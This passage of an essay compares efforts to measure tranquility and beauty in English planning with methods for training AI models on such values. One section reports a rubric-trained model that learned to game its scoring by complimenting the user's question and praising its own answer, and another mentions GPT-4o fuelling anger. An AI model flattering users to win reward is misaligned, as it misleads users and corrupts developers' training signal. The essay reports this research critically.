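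But the protesters are a poor sample of users. They chose to post under a hashtag meant to save the model, and people who were happy with GPT-5 had no equivalent hashtag. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, about ten posts each, so a small number of devoted users could have shaped the percentages. The sorting is also provisional, because on a test of 200 posts, a human coder agreed only moderately with a majority of five language models about which posts mentioned style and quality (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

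Usage figures suggest that few people felt this strongly. In January 2026, OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune estimated at about 100,000 people. That percentage probably understates demand among people who had the option, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. If one user in twenty could choose it, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could. Wu also notes that since September 2025, ChatGPT had sometimes switched sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, whatever the user had selected. This gave people who valued GPT-4o most for such conversations less reason to keep choosing it.

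Asking people to rate a list of qualities gives a different kind of evidence. In the data that Chen and colleagues reanalyzed, participants rated creativity and fluency, among other attributes. A list can remind people of qualities they would not have thought to mention, but it also makes it easy to call everything important. Fluency is also very different from grace. ChatGPT's settings now let users choose a style and adjust warmth and enthusiasm, so records of what people select could be more informative than their ratings.

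A better survey would ask a random sample of users to say in their own words what made a recent reply good or bad, and only then show them a list that included beauty and calm. It could also make people choose, for instance between a more graceful letter and a more complete one, since almost nobody will say they are against beauty when they don't have to give anything up for it.

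## Planning: measuring tranquility and livability, and writing beauty into policy

After people are asked about calm and beauty, someone still has to turn their answers into a rule that others can apply. People in planning have tried to do this for decades. Researchers have scored every part of England for tranquility, publishers rank cities by livability, and British ministers have written beauty into national policy and then taken much of it out. None of them used a reward model, so their difficulties come from the values themselves and from the people who have to apply them.

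### Scoring a landscape

Simon Rendel of the firm ASH Consulting developed the first tranquility maps in 1991 for a Department of Transport study. In 1995 a government agency and the countryside charity Campaign to Protect Rural England (CPRE) published maps of all of England. A place counted as tranquil if it was far enough from roads, towns, airports and power stations. Experts had chosen this definition. It covered only things that spoil tranquility, so a remote field qualified even if it was dreary.

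CPRE's *Mapping Tranquillity* (2005) describes a pilot that started with the public instead. Researchers from two universities asked local groups and countryside visitors in northeast England what tranquility meant to them. People answered in their own words, mentioning wildlife, rivers, traffic noise and barking dogs. The researchers matched each kind of answer with national data that could represent it, and weighted each kind by its importance in the responses. As in preference learning, nobody had to define the value. But these participants named the things that affected it, for better or worse, whereas a rater only picks the better of two replies.

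The researchers then divided the land into 250-meter squares and scored each one. Good features made up 44% of the overall score and bad ones 56%. If every feature has a level between 0 and 1, a simplified version of the formula is

$$T = 0.44\sum_i w_i x_i \;-\; 0.56\sum_j v_j y_j$$

where $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the levels of the good and bad features, and $w_i$ and $v_j$ are their weights. The table applies the pilot's weights to an imaginary riverside meadow with a road in view. Features that the meadow lacks, such as a view of the sea, are left out.

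| Feature | Weight within its group | Level in the meadow | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 30 | 0.8 | 24 |
| Openness | 24 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Rivers | 21 | 1.0 | 21 |
| Low noise | 20 | 0.7 | 14 |
| Presence of other people | 60 | 0.2 | −12 |
| Visible roads | 12 | 0.5 | −6 |
| General signs of human impact | 10 | 0.2 | −2 |
| Noise from roads, trains and towns | 7 | 0.3 | −2.1 |

The good features add up to 71 points and the bad ones to 22.1, so the meadow scores 0.44 × 71 − 0.56 × 22.1, or 18.9. Under these weights, a busy footpath lowers the score more than a bypass does. If the riverside path becomes popular and the level of other people rises to 0.8, the score drops to −1.3. If someone builds a bypass instead, with the road in full view and the noise as bad as it can be, the score drops only to 6.6.

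Adding up points also lets good features offset bad ones. A river adds 9.2 points to the final score, while a road in full view subtracts 6.7. But CPRE's *Saving tranquil places*, a booklet about the later national map, warns that intrusions such as roads and pylons easily overwhelm the features that make a place tranquil. A weighted sum cannot represent this, because the river adds the same 9.2 points whether or not anyone can hear it over the traffic.

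For the national map, researchers interviewed more than 1,300 visitors at countryside sites in five districts. They also showed people photographs of man-made structures at various distances to find out how much intrusion they would tolerate. They then scored every 500-meter square in England using 44 factors. Seeing a natural landscape was the top answer to what tranquility is, followed by hearing birdsong. For what tranquility is not, the top answer was constant traffic noise, followed by seeing lots of people.

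Two squares on CPRE's map can have the same score for quite different reasons. CPRE set no threshold for tranquility, because any threshold would be arbitrary and a moderately calm spot near a city might matter a great deal to the people who live there. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell a planning officer how much loss is too much, which is the usual question. The map is also too coarse for many decisions. An acoustics paper, *The Assessment of Tranquillity and Noise Impact on Areas of Quiet Character*, points out that CPRE's method does not give high-resolution results for specific sites, and that no measure of tranquility is in wide use.

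The new method's scores also can't be compared with the 1995 maps, so CPRE kept using the older, cruder kind of map, which shows only intrusion, to track change. According to CPRE's *Give peace a chance* (2015), the share of England disturbed by noise or the sight of development rose from 41% in the early 1990s to about 50% in 2007.

The square of England that scored highest for tranquility was a boggy patch of Humble Hill in Northumberland. Its exact location stayed secret until 2014, when an academic writing a book about soundscapes persuaded the researchers to release it (Green, 2015, *A 'tranquility map' of England would ensure countryside is protected, research says*). Secrecy made some sense, because publicizing the most peaceful place in the country could attract enough visitors to lower its score.

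### A test in the Lake District

Friends of the Lake District's *Tranquillity Mapping in the Lake District* (2025) aims to improve on the earlier methods. The charity commissioned the study from two mapping firms, which criticize two common shortcuts. One is to record only whether a road or building is visible from a place. A distant road then counts as much as a nearby one, and a road hidden behind a hill doesn't count even if a walker can hear it. The other is to draw a circle of fixed radius around each source of disturbance and treat everything inside it as equally disturbed, although sound and sightlines depend on wind, slopes and trees.

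The study's own model combines eleven features that detract from tranquility. It calculates how much of each feature someone would see, with an effect that fades over distance. Towns, major roads, road noise and recreational use each have 15% of the weight, other buildings have 10%, and the rest goes to features such as railways, wind turbines and conifer plantations. For recreational use, the researchers relied on a map of where people record runs, rides and walks with the fitness app Strava.

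Four features contribute to tranquility: views of the sea, open water, native woodland and open fell (the local word for upland hillside). At each point, the model uses only the highest-scoring feature instead of adding the four together. A bare shore with a superb view of a lake therefore gets the full score, and native woodland there would add nothing, whereas in the 2005 pilot it probably would have raised the score. People's answers to "What is tranquility?" don't show which rule is right, so the researchers have to choose, and their choice affects the map as much as a weight does.

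To see how much such choices matter, the researchers varied the weights at random over many runs, and separately removed one feature at a time. The most tranquil tenth of the park shifted around its edges, but its core in the high fells and remote valleys hardly moved. So the weights don't have to be exactly right for the map to show the most tranquil places. But both tests use the same list of features, so neither can reveal that an important one is missing.

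The researchers asked the public to mark tranquil and non-tranquil areas on a map, and 124 people did so, 99 with a digital spray can and the rest with pen and paper. Spraying suits tranquility, which has no sharp boundary, because people can cover an area thickly or faintly. Those who used the digital version also said how confident they were.

The researchers combined the answers with a method that discounts repetition. If a hundred people say that a popular peak is too crowded to be tranquil, the hundredth answer adds much less information than the first, because the people may have influenced one another or read the same news. The usual way of fitting a reward model instead treats every comparison as independent evidence, so a habit that many raters share, such as a liking for familiar wording, can look like many separate judgments.

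The study reports that the public's map closely matched the model. The two broadly agree, with the calmest areas in the remote fells and the least calm around the main towns. But the researchers compared the maps by eye, and the charity recruited most of the participants through its own mailing list and events, so the participants may share its idea of tranquility.

The public's map differed most notably from the model around the main towns and the roads between them, where it showed much larger areas of low tranquility. The model placed the western coastal plain among the least tranquil parts of the park because it has plenty of roads and buildings and few of the views that raise the score, but the few participants who marked it found it strongly tranquil. The plain gets few visitors, and over half of all participants mentioned the absence of other people when explaining what made a place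 tranquil. Friends of the Lake District suggest that the weights, which came from focus groups and a national survey, may not suit a park under such heavy pressure from tourism. The presence of other people, which may be the most important factor, had 60% of the negative weight in the 2005 pilot but only 15% in this model.

The disagreement about the coast barely shows on the public's map. To stop a few enthusiasts from deciding the result, the method lowered the score of any place that fewer than 20 people had marked. On the coastal plain, this cut the estimated probability of tranquility from about 0.8 to about 0.3. The precaution is reasonable in general, but it works against tranquility because places are often calm when few people go there, which also leaves few people to mark them. The filters in NVIDIA's rating data, which drop slight and disputed preferences, could have a similar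 effect on grace.

There may also be no single set of weights that suits everyone. In *Broadly engaging with tranquillity in protected landscapes*, Hewlett, Harding and colleagues (2017) found that the meaning of tranquility varies between individuals and between groups, including policy makers, the public and visitors. A lakeside path may feel quiet to someone from Manchester and busy to someone from a nearby village, and a map based on their average opinion could be wrong for both.

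### From a map to a policy

In 2012, five years after the national map, the government mentioned tranquility for the first time in the National Planning Policy Framework, which guides planning decisions throughout England. The government told local authorities to identify and protect tranquil areas that had remained relatively undisturbed by noise. This wording turns a broad value into one that people can partly check with a sound meter, but it would not stop someone from building a large, quiet warehouse that blocks a view.

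Three years later, CPRE asked 374 planning authorities and managers of protected landscapes what they had done about it. Only 69 replied, and 29 of them (about two-fifths) had a tranquility policy. Most of the 29 were in National Parks or other protected landscapes, and most had adopted their policies before 2012. About one in seven authorities responsible for ordinary towns and countryside had a policy. Only four respondents had written an entirely new policy because of the framework. CPRE concedes that authorities that care about tranquility were probably more likely to reply, so the true proportion with a policy may be lower.

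Of the 40 authorities without a policy, 31 did not plan to develop one. When asked why, more than half said their local plan had already been too far advanced when the framework came out. Nearly two-thirds chose at least three of four other reasons: lack of a clear definition, lack of detail in the policy, lack of detail in the official guidance, and lack of suitable evidence. Only 22 authorities answered this question, and CPRE had an interest in the result because it was campaigning for better maps and guidance at the time. Still, a national map had been available for eight years, and many planners did not feel able to use it. In Green's report, the government replied that national policy already made clear that such areas should be identified and protected.

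### Ranking cities

Livability indices try to measure something broader. One of the best known is the Global Liveability Index, which the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, publishes every year. It gives 173 cities a score out of 100, based on about 30 indicators in five categories.

| Category | Weight | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 25% | Crime, terrorism, civil unrest |
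| Culture and environment | 25% | Climate, corruption, censorship, sport, culture, food and drink |
| Healthcare | 20% | Availability and quality of public and private care |
| Infrastructure | 20% | Roads, public transport, housing, water, energy |
| Education | 10% | Private schools, indicators of public education |

The index has no indicator for beautiful streets, quiet or parks. The closest is the availability of culture, one of nine indicators that share the 25% weight for culture and environment, so it makes up about 2.8% of the total score. A city could demolish its most beautiful district and keep its score if the availability of culture didn't change. The index also leaves out the cost of living.

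These omissions make more sense given the index's purpose, which is to help companies decide how much extra to pay employees they send abroad. The publisher suggests no allowance for cities that score above 80, and 20% of salary for those at 50 or below. For that purpose, safe water matters much more than a pretty square. But a measure designed to detect hardship is poorly suited to comparing cities that have hardly any, which is a problem when people read the top of the list as a ranking of the best places to live. Copenhagen came first in 2025 with a score of 98, about one point ahead of its closest rivals.

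In 2012, an architect named Filippo Lovato won a contest that the publisher co-sponsored. His ranking added a category for the physical character of a city, with indicators such as green space, sprawl, pollution and natural assets, and gave it a quarter of the weight. Hong Kong came first among the 70 cities he compared. Lovato's weights were as debatable as the originals, so the result doesn't prove that Hong Kong is the best city to live in, but it does mean that the familiar order depends partly on leaving these indicators out.

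It is less clear that cities have used the index to plan. Melbourne ranked first for seven years in a row, from 2011 to 2017, and its politicians advertised the fact, but that doesn't show that they planned by it. The index would be hard to plan by, because much of the score depends on things that a city council can't control, such as the climate, censorship and the threat of terrorism. When Vancouver lost first place in 2011, the publisher cited closures of the Malahat highway, which is across the water on Vancouver Island, where the city's planners had little control.

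### What planners' measures missed

Planners have relied on simpler measures. In *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961), the writer Jane Jacobs recounts a conversation with a planner about the North End, an old and crowded district of Boston. The planner called it the city's worst slum because it had 275 homes to the acre. But when he looked up its other statistics, he found a death rate of 8.8 per thousand, compared with 11.2 for the whole city, and rates of disease and delinquency among the lowest in Boston. He admitted that he liked to go there to enjoy the street life, yet he still thought the city would have to rebuild the district.

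This is close to what Nguyen calls value capture. The planner could recognize a good neighborhood when he walked through one, but he trusted a density figure over what he saw. Part of Jacobs's evidence is also a measurement, the low death rate, so the story does not count against measurement in general. The planner had better numbers in his own office, but his profession had taught him to look at density.

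Jacobs also describes a housing project in East Harlem whose tenants hated its large rectangular lawn. A social worker couldn't understand why until one tenant explained that the builders had knocked down their homes and scattered their friends, and there was nowhere nearby to buy a newspaper or a cup of coffee, but important visitors came and admired the grass. A plan with a lawn looks better and scores higher on green space, but the tenants were judging the place by what they could do there.

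In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argues that such mistakes follow from how large organizations work. Distant officials need simple records, and they then tend to remake the world to fit those records. Scott's best-known example is forestry in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Germany. Foresters who wanted to predict timber yields cleared mixed woodland and planted straight rows of same-age spruce. The first generation of trees grew very well, but the second did much worse because the foresters had removed the undergrowth, insects and fungi that kept the soil fertile. They later installed nesting boxes and introduced ants to replace some of what they had removed.

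The foresters eventually discovered the damage from neglecting the soil because timber depends on soil, and timber yield was the one number they were watching. There may be no such feedback for beauty, since an assistant's letters could become less graceful without lowering its helpfulness ratings.

Scott applies Jacobs's work to planned cities such as Brasília, whose designers valued visual order. The city is striking from the air, but many of its early residents missed the corners, shops and crowded sidewalks of the places they had left. Its planners cared about beauty but judged it from drawings and models. Raters who judge a garden from its plan have the same limited view. Jacobs had already insisted that "a city cannot be a work of art" and warned against designing cities for their appearance.

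Both books use cases selected to support an argument, and neither reports how often simple measures worked well. The same kind of official record-keeping helped cities build sewers and trace epidemics. The books' examples show how a measure can fail but provide little evidence of how often that happens.

### Beauty in national policy

England then tried the opposite approach, putting the word "beauty" into policy and leaving people to judge it. The idea came largely from a government commission chaired by the philosopher Roger Scruton and Nicholas Boys Smith, who founded Create Streets, an organization that promotes traditional street design. In *Living with Beauty* (2020), the commission urged planners to ask for beauty, refuse ugliness and promote stewardship. It defined beauty broadly, as including "everything that promotes a healthy and happy life". This answers the objection that beauty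 is only about façades, but it gives little help to an official deciding whether a particular block of flats is beautiful.

The 2021 edition of the National Planning Policy Framework contained five references to beauty in the built environment, and the December 2023 edition contained eleven. The new government elected in July 2024 cut the number of references that December, explaining that many people find the term "subjective and difficult to define". The design chapter still opened with a call for "high quality, beautiful and sustainable buildings and places". A draft published in December 2025 almost removed beauty from the design policies, though the final text of August 2026 may treat the word differently.

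The government had a practical case against using the word "beautiful" in planning policy. A planning refusal can cost a developer a lot of money, so developers need to predict what a council will accept. A council that disliked a scheme for other reasons could also call it ugly, and the developer would struggle to prove otherwise. Angela Rayner, the minister responsible in 2024, said that the word meant different things to different people and was being used to block development. The government had promised 1.5 million new homes within five years. It could still rely on the National Design Guide, which describes ten characteristics of a well-designed place, including its identity, built form, public spaces and use of nature, but not beauty.

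Two officials can have the same drawings and the same national policy and still disagree about whether a design is good enough. In April 2023 Michael Gove, then the minister in charge of planning, refused permission for 165 homes at Cranbrook, in a protected landscape in Kent. He thought the design too generic and suburban for its setting, but the planning inspector who had heard the evidence had recommended approval. The developer went to court, and the government conceded that Gove's decision was legally flawed. A single case can't establish how often such disagreements occur, but it shows why a developer would want a clearer test.

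Boys Smith has long argued that beauty is not too subjective to plan by, because most people's preferences in streets and buildings are similar enough to measure. He also argues that new housing meets less local opposition when residents find it attractive. If he is right, removing the word could make it harder to build homes. His argument depends on how much people agree, which is hard to infer from how difficult beauty is to define. When people compared literary passages, trained writers agreed fairly well without a definition of good prose, while general readers hardly agreed at all. Planners who relied on public taste would first have to find out whether the public agrees about buildings as much as the trained writers did about prose, or as little as the general readers. They would also have to decide what to do when architects and residents disagree.

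Research by Matthew Carmona, a professor of planning at University College London, suggests that the wording of a policy may matter less than how councils apply it. In 2020 he led an audit of 142 large housing developments in England. Assessors scored each one on 17 aspects of design. They judged about three-quarters mediocre or poor, and concluded that councils should have refused one in five. National policy at the time already called for good design. Among the worst features were roads designed only for traffic, and badly placed parking and bins. Councils had approved these developments even though planners can describe such faults without using the word "beautiful".

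Planning appeals offer some evidence that national policy can change this. When a council refuses a scheme, the developer can appeal to a government inspector, and councils that expect to lose tend not to refuse. In a later study, *Appealing Design*, Carmona and Valentina Giordano found that inspectors gave design more weight after the 2021 revision, and that councils had a better chance of winning when they refused a large housing scheme for poor design. The same revision also told councils to refuse development that is not well designed, especially where it ignores local design policies, and encouraged them to write local design codes. Inspectors can apply those instructions without having any view about beauty, so it would be a mistake to credit the change to the revision's five references to beauty.

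The instruction to refuse bad design sets a minimum standard, which is easier to defend at an appeal than a demand for beauty. Like the rules that Sibley allowed, a design code can exclude faults such as blank walls at street level or a row of garages facing the road. A street that follows the code may still be dull, but it is less likely to be dreadful. That would be a large improvement for councils where one in five approved schemes should have been refused.

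### When natural beauty comes first

The government dropped most references to built beauty because "beauty" was hard to define, but natural beauty has been part of English law since 1949 without a full definition. The act that created the National Parks gave them two purposes, to preserve natural beauty and to promote public enjoyment. These can conflict, since visitors bring noise to a quiet valley.

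In 1974, a committee chaired by Lord Sandford proposed that park authorities first try to reconcile conserving natural beauty with public enjoyment, and give priority to conservation if they can't. Friends of the Lake District note that this rule, known as the Sandford Principle, has been law since the Environment Act of 1995, and they apply it to tranquility as well. That reading is reasonable because official guidance treats relative tranquility as one of the factors that make up natural beauty. The act only requires authorities to give conservation "greater weight" when the two purposes conflict, which leaves them more room for judgment than an absolute priority would.

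The principle doesn't require the authority to calculate how much enjoyment would justify a loss of beauty, only to decide whether the two can coexist. On Windermere, England's largest lake, the authority decided that water-skiing and tranquility could not. A speed limit of 10 miles per hour came into force in 2005 and effectively ended water-skiing there. Water-skiers lost something real, and many of them objected. A weighted score might have favored them, because it is much easier to count boats than people on the shore who would have liked some quiet.

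Planners can manage with an undefined term here partly because they seldom have to apply it from scratch. Officials decide once, after a long inquiry, that an area is beautiful enough to be a National Park, and from then on anyone can check the boundary on a map. Under a rule about beautiful housing, hundreds of councils with different tastes and little time would have to judge every application afresh. An assistant is in a position more like the councils', since each letter or garden plan it works on is new.

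The principle also settles only conflicts between a park's own two purposes, so it does not by itself stop a road or housing estate proposed for another reason. It depends, too, on the authority being willing to say that a conflict exists, which is easier with a few speedboats than with millions of people who arrive by car and go for a walk. One participant in the 2025 mapping study preferred to walk the high hills in winter because in the summer months "almost nowhere in the Lakes is tranquil."

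## Ways to put the value into the training objective

English planners had to put their standards into words because hundreds of officials had to apply them. AI developers have more options. Some approaches let people point to good work or choose between drafts without explaining why. Others require them to name the value, list criteria for it, or describe what they look for.

### Training on good examples

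A developer can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a chosen set of texts so that it becomes more likely to produce similar writing. The people choosing the texts have to recognize good work, but they don't have to score it or describe what makes it good. For admired authors, they can rely on judgments that readers and critics have already made.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested this in their 2025 experiment, where trained writers and general readers had ranked AI and human passages in opposite orders. They fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of individual authors. Each training example paired a passage with a description of its content, so the model learned how that author would write up given material. Readers then compared the model's passages with human writers' imitations of the same authors. The table shows roughly how often readers chose the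 AI passage. The prompting figures cover three models, and the fine-tuning figures cover only ChatGPT.

| Readers | Question | Prompted with instructions and samples | Fine-tuned on the author's works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
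| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

Both groups liked the AI passages more after fine-tuning, so a developer would not have had to choose which group to please. Fine-tuning cost a median of $81 per author, though using living authors' books this way is legally contested.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's analysis suggests that much of the improvement from fine-tuning came from removing marks of machine writing, such as a high density of clichés. AI-text detectors flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. The human passages were also imitations, written by writers from graduate programs, so the result doesn't mean that readers would prefer the model to the authors being imitated.

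An author's style may not suit the occasion, either. A model that learned from a master of cold irony could write excellent fiction but bad condolence letters. Good condolence letters are also harder to collect than novels, because most are private.

Training on examples has an advantage for tranquility, though, because raters can hardly judge from a plan how calm a garden will feel. If developers choose gardens that visitors found calm and train the model on the plans for them, the visitors' experience affects the training even though the model is trained only on plans.

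Later preference training can undo the benefit. Suppose fine-tuning on examples multiplies the odds of a graceful letter over a plain one by ten, but raters then score the plain letter 2 points higher because it is more complete. If $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model, is 1, ideal training divides the graceful letter's odds by about 7, which leaves them slightly higher than before fine-tuning. If $\beta$ is 0.1, training divides the odds by nearly half a billion, so the tenfold gain makes no practical difference. Examples therefore work best as the last step or with a strong penalty.

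### Using trained judges

Developers can keep the usual comparisons but ask people with more practice to make them. The judges have to notice the quality and choose by it, but they still don't have to define it.

Trained judges cost more per verdict, but their verdicts can also be more informative. In the literary experiment, trained writers agreed with one another far more than general readers did. The measured agreement implies that a trained writer picks their group's favorite passage about 82% of the time and a general reader about 64%, assuming that each reader does so with a fixed probability and that the AI passage is the favorite about half the time. A majority vote of nine general readers would be roughly as reliable as one trained writer, so a trained judge could be cheaper overall even at several times the price per verdict. Adding more general readers would measure general taste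 more precisely, but it would not show what trained writers prefer.

Expert judgments are scarce even for a large company. For their story reward model, Li and colleagues at Alibaba started with over 4,000 pairs that professional screenwriters had compared. To get more, they had several leading language models judge further pairs, and kept a pair only if every model chose the same story in both presentation orders. Requiring unanimity probably removed many careless judgments. It also favored pairs where the difference was obvious to a language model, and it could not remove a bias that all the models shared.

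The reward model learned from screenwriters which story was better. The screenwriters' data didn't record why they preferred it, so the model learned how to explain the choice from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model.

The reward model's training counted a correct verdict reached with low confidence three times as much as one reached with high confidence. NVIDIA did nearly the reverse with its raters, counting a slight preference a third as much as a strong one. A quality like grace usually matters in close cases, so giving them more weight should suit it. The drawback is that some uncertain correct verdicts are lucky guesses, and the extra weight reinforces whatever reasoning came before them.

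Developers also have to decide which experts to ask. Screenwriters may care most about how a scene moves, and graduates of writing programs about voice and imagery. For condolence letters, the best judges might be people who have received many of them. A panel of novelists would probably improve the sentences, but it could teach the assistant to write letters that draw attention to their prose.

### Naming the value in written principles

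A company can instead write down what it wants and train the model to follow the document. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticizes its own replies against written principles, and the results become training data, as Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Positive Alignment*. The model can also use a principle to choose the better of two replies, which produces comparisons for a reward model without a human rater. Anthropic has Claude use the current constitution to write and rank training examples.

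OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company trains models toward the behavior the Spec describes and tests them on scenarios that cover as many of its statements as possible. Instruction-following, safety and personality often require different training methods, so after adding a value to the document, developers still have to decide how to teach it and turn the words into training data or a test.

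OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values. Faithfulness to what people intend is the foundation, and the others are minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. That is encouraging for grace, which users seldom ask for.

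Beauty is not one of the five values, though care is probably the closest. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant norms and "doing work people can rely on". An assistant that attended to a mourner's circumstances might well mention the bees. The definition helps less with a garden plan, because a plan can be reliable and still ugly.

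The same update removed most of the detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer. An earlier version included a section on the model's default conversational style, which OpenAI described as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the deletions included kindness and whole sections on loving humanity and being curious: "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire." Grace could likewise be treated as decoration and left to the user's taste, but someone who considers it part of treating a mourner well will want it in every condolence letter.

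There is a good case for OpenAI's change. Tastes differ, and Nguyen argues that people have to adjust aesthetic values to themselves. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a system trained to promote a good life can become paternalistic if its makers build in their own hidden standards. Formatting rules were also unlikely to produce a graceful letter.

But people's preferences are hard to learn from a chat. OpenAI said in March 2026 that context alone can override defaults for tone and style, while only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness. If grace counts as style, a hurried, badly typed request could be enough to make a model drop it. Testers also have less to check when the document is shorter, although OpenAI has separate tests for personality and style.

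The new Spec does more to encourage calm. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI notes that a user "might regret sending an angry email" and wants the model to help them reflect. But the model should not treat its guess about what the user will later think as a decision the user has already made. An assistant that followed this guidance would be less likely to fuel anger the way GPT-4o did in April 2025.

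Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on virtue with the Spec's rules of action, and thinks that the October update widened the difference. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic wants Claude to be able, where appropriate, "to appreciate the beauty and wonder of the world." This is a hope about Claude's character, not a standard for its replies. The passage on helpfulness is more relevant to a condolence letter, because there Anthropic asks Claude to meet users' unstated standards. Anthropic also wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging, which rules out content that keeps people scrolling after they have stopped enjoying it.

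It is hard to tell which document is better for beauty. A model with good character may write gracefully without a rule about it, as considerate people often do, but many considerate people write clumsily. The published evidence is mostly about general compliance. OpenAI reports that its models follow the Spec better across the board, though part of that improvement comes from testing older models against newer policies. Compliance tests can't detect progress on a quality that the Spec leaves out.

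Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, are skeptical of written principles in general. When the public helped write principles for an AI system, one result was "The AI should be fun," which they consider impossible to apply consistently. They also describe a student who asks a helpful assistant for the answers to a take-home exam. The word "helpful" doesn't settle whether the assistant should give the answers, refuse or explain the concepts. English planning officials had the same trouble with "beautiful." A language model may do better with the word than a busy official, because it has learned from a great deal of writing about beautiful things, but developers can't easily check how it interprets the word.

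Examples in the document could help. The Spec illustrates some principles with a good and a bad reply to the same request, usually near a difficult boundary. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give no guidance in hard cases. A useful example for grace would show two competent condolence letters, only one of which a mourner would keep.

### Scoring by rubric

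A rubric replaces the name of a value with a list of criteria. A judge, usually a language model, decides whether a reply meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, c_i(x,y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $c_i(x,y)$ is 1 if reply $y$ to request $x$ meets it and 0 if not.

Suppose a user writes late at night that they have sent a client called Harlow a report with the wrong total, and that they can't stop thinking about it. A developer who wants a calm, well-made reply might use this rubric:

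| Criterion | Weight | How a reply can meet it and miss the point |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges how the user feels | 2 | Opens with a stock phrase about stress |
| Uses a detail from the message | 2 | Repeats the client's name |
| Avoids exclamation marks and alarming words | 2 | Lists everything that could go wrong, in flat prose |
| Gives no more than three steps | 2 | Packs several tasks into each step |
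| Stays under 100 words | 1 | Is curt |
| Ends without a question or an offer of more help | 1 | Stops at the most worrying point |

The following reply would get full marks but would also keep the user awake: "I understand that sending Harlow the wrong total is stressful. First, correct it, recheck every other figure and find out who approved the report. Second, tell your manager, the client and anyone who relied on it. Third, prepare to explain why nobody noticed, and whether earlier reports have the same problem." A calmer reply might include two sentences to send in the morning and a note that nothing can be done before then.

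The developer could add a criterion for telling the user what can wait. Training would then favor replies that say something can wait, even when nothing can. Each new criterion fixes a fault that somebody has noticed, much as a building design code rules out blank walls, but meeting all the criteria doesn't guarantee the value they were written to capture. Because the score is a weighted average, a reply can also make up for a cold opening by being short.

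Training with rubrics has produced better results than this example might suggest. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang, Zhuang and colleagues built more than 10,000 rubrics and trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 examples. Its average score on open-ended benchmarks, including tests of creative writing, rose by 5.2 points. They also used style rubrics to make its replies sound less like typical AI writing. However, language models grade several of the writing benchmarks, and they may share tastes with the model that applied the rubrics.

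Early in training, the model also learned to exploit the scoring by opening replies with a compliment on the user's question and closing them with praise for its own answer. Huang and colleagues added a rubric to catch both habits and let it cancel the reward from the other rubrics. They also reduced the extra credit for doing very well on a single criterion, so that a reply could not make up for neglecting the rest. Both changes are sensible, but the researchers had to notice the fault first, and a slow loss of grace is harder to notice than flattery at the start of a reply.

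Rubrics have done less to help models recognize good writing, as the modest scores on WritingPreferenceBench suggest. Perhaps a rubric, whoever writes it, tends to contain the reasons that are easiest to state, as the students' explanations of their poster choices did.

### Recording what people attend to

Edelman and colleagues want to replace both bare preferences and loose text with "thick models of value", structured descriptions that limit what can count as a value without deciding which values people should hold. They compare these models to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but not what they talk about. For example, a model might exclude anything, such as wealth, that a person wants only as a means to something else. It might require each value to come with a reason or a connection to a real practice, or accept a new value only if it corrects an omission in an old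 one.

They argue that ordinary preference learning depends on such a theory anyway. There are infinitely many comparisons a developer could ask people to make, and choosing among them requires an idea of what to look for. This is true of grace, because raters can teach it only through pairs in which it varies, and a developer with no notion of grace will not know how to find those pairs.

The best-developed version is the values card, which Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman introduced in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They define values as the criteria people use in making choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. A chatbot interviews someone about what they would pay attention to in a difficult choice, then summarizes the answers on a card. Other participants see pairs of cards and judge whether a person who moved from one to the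 other would have become wiser about that situation. These judgments link the cards into a "moral graph", and the cards that people judge wisest for a situation can guide how a model responds to it.

A card for a quiet garden might list what the designer should attend to: places where nothing needs doing, sounds that a person notices only after sitting for a while, and unobtrusive views. This is closer to what the owner wants than a count of plants or a noise limit. The same card could apply to a balcony or a hospital courtyard, where the garden's original plan would be useless. A card for the condolence letter could record that a reader chose it for its grace and not its brevity, a reason that an ordinary comparison leaves out.

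Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried the process with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, including how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share considered the final graph fair even if their own value had not ranked highest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest although nobody had named them as experts. If the same happened with condolence letters, developers could learn from bereaved people without first deciding whose taste should count.

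These results are still far from showing that training on the cards would make an assistant more graceful. The questions were about moral advice, and the study measured what participants thought of the process, not the behavior of a model trained on the cards. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models of value are still mostly theoretical and that few people have implemented them.

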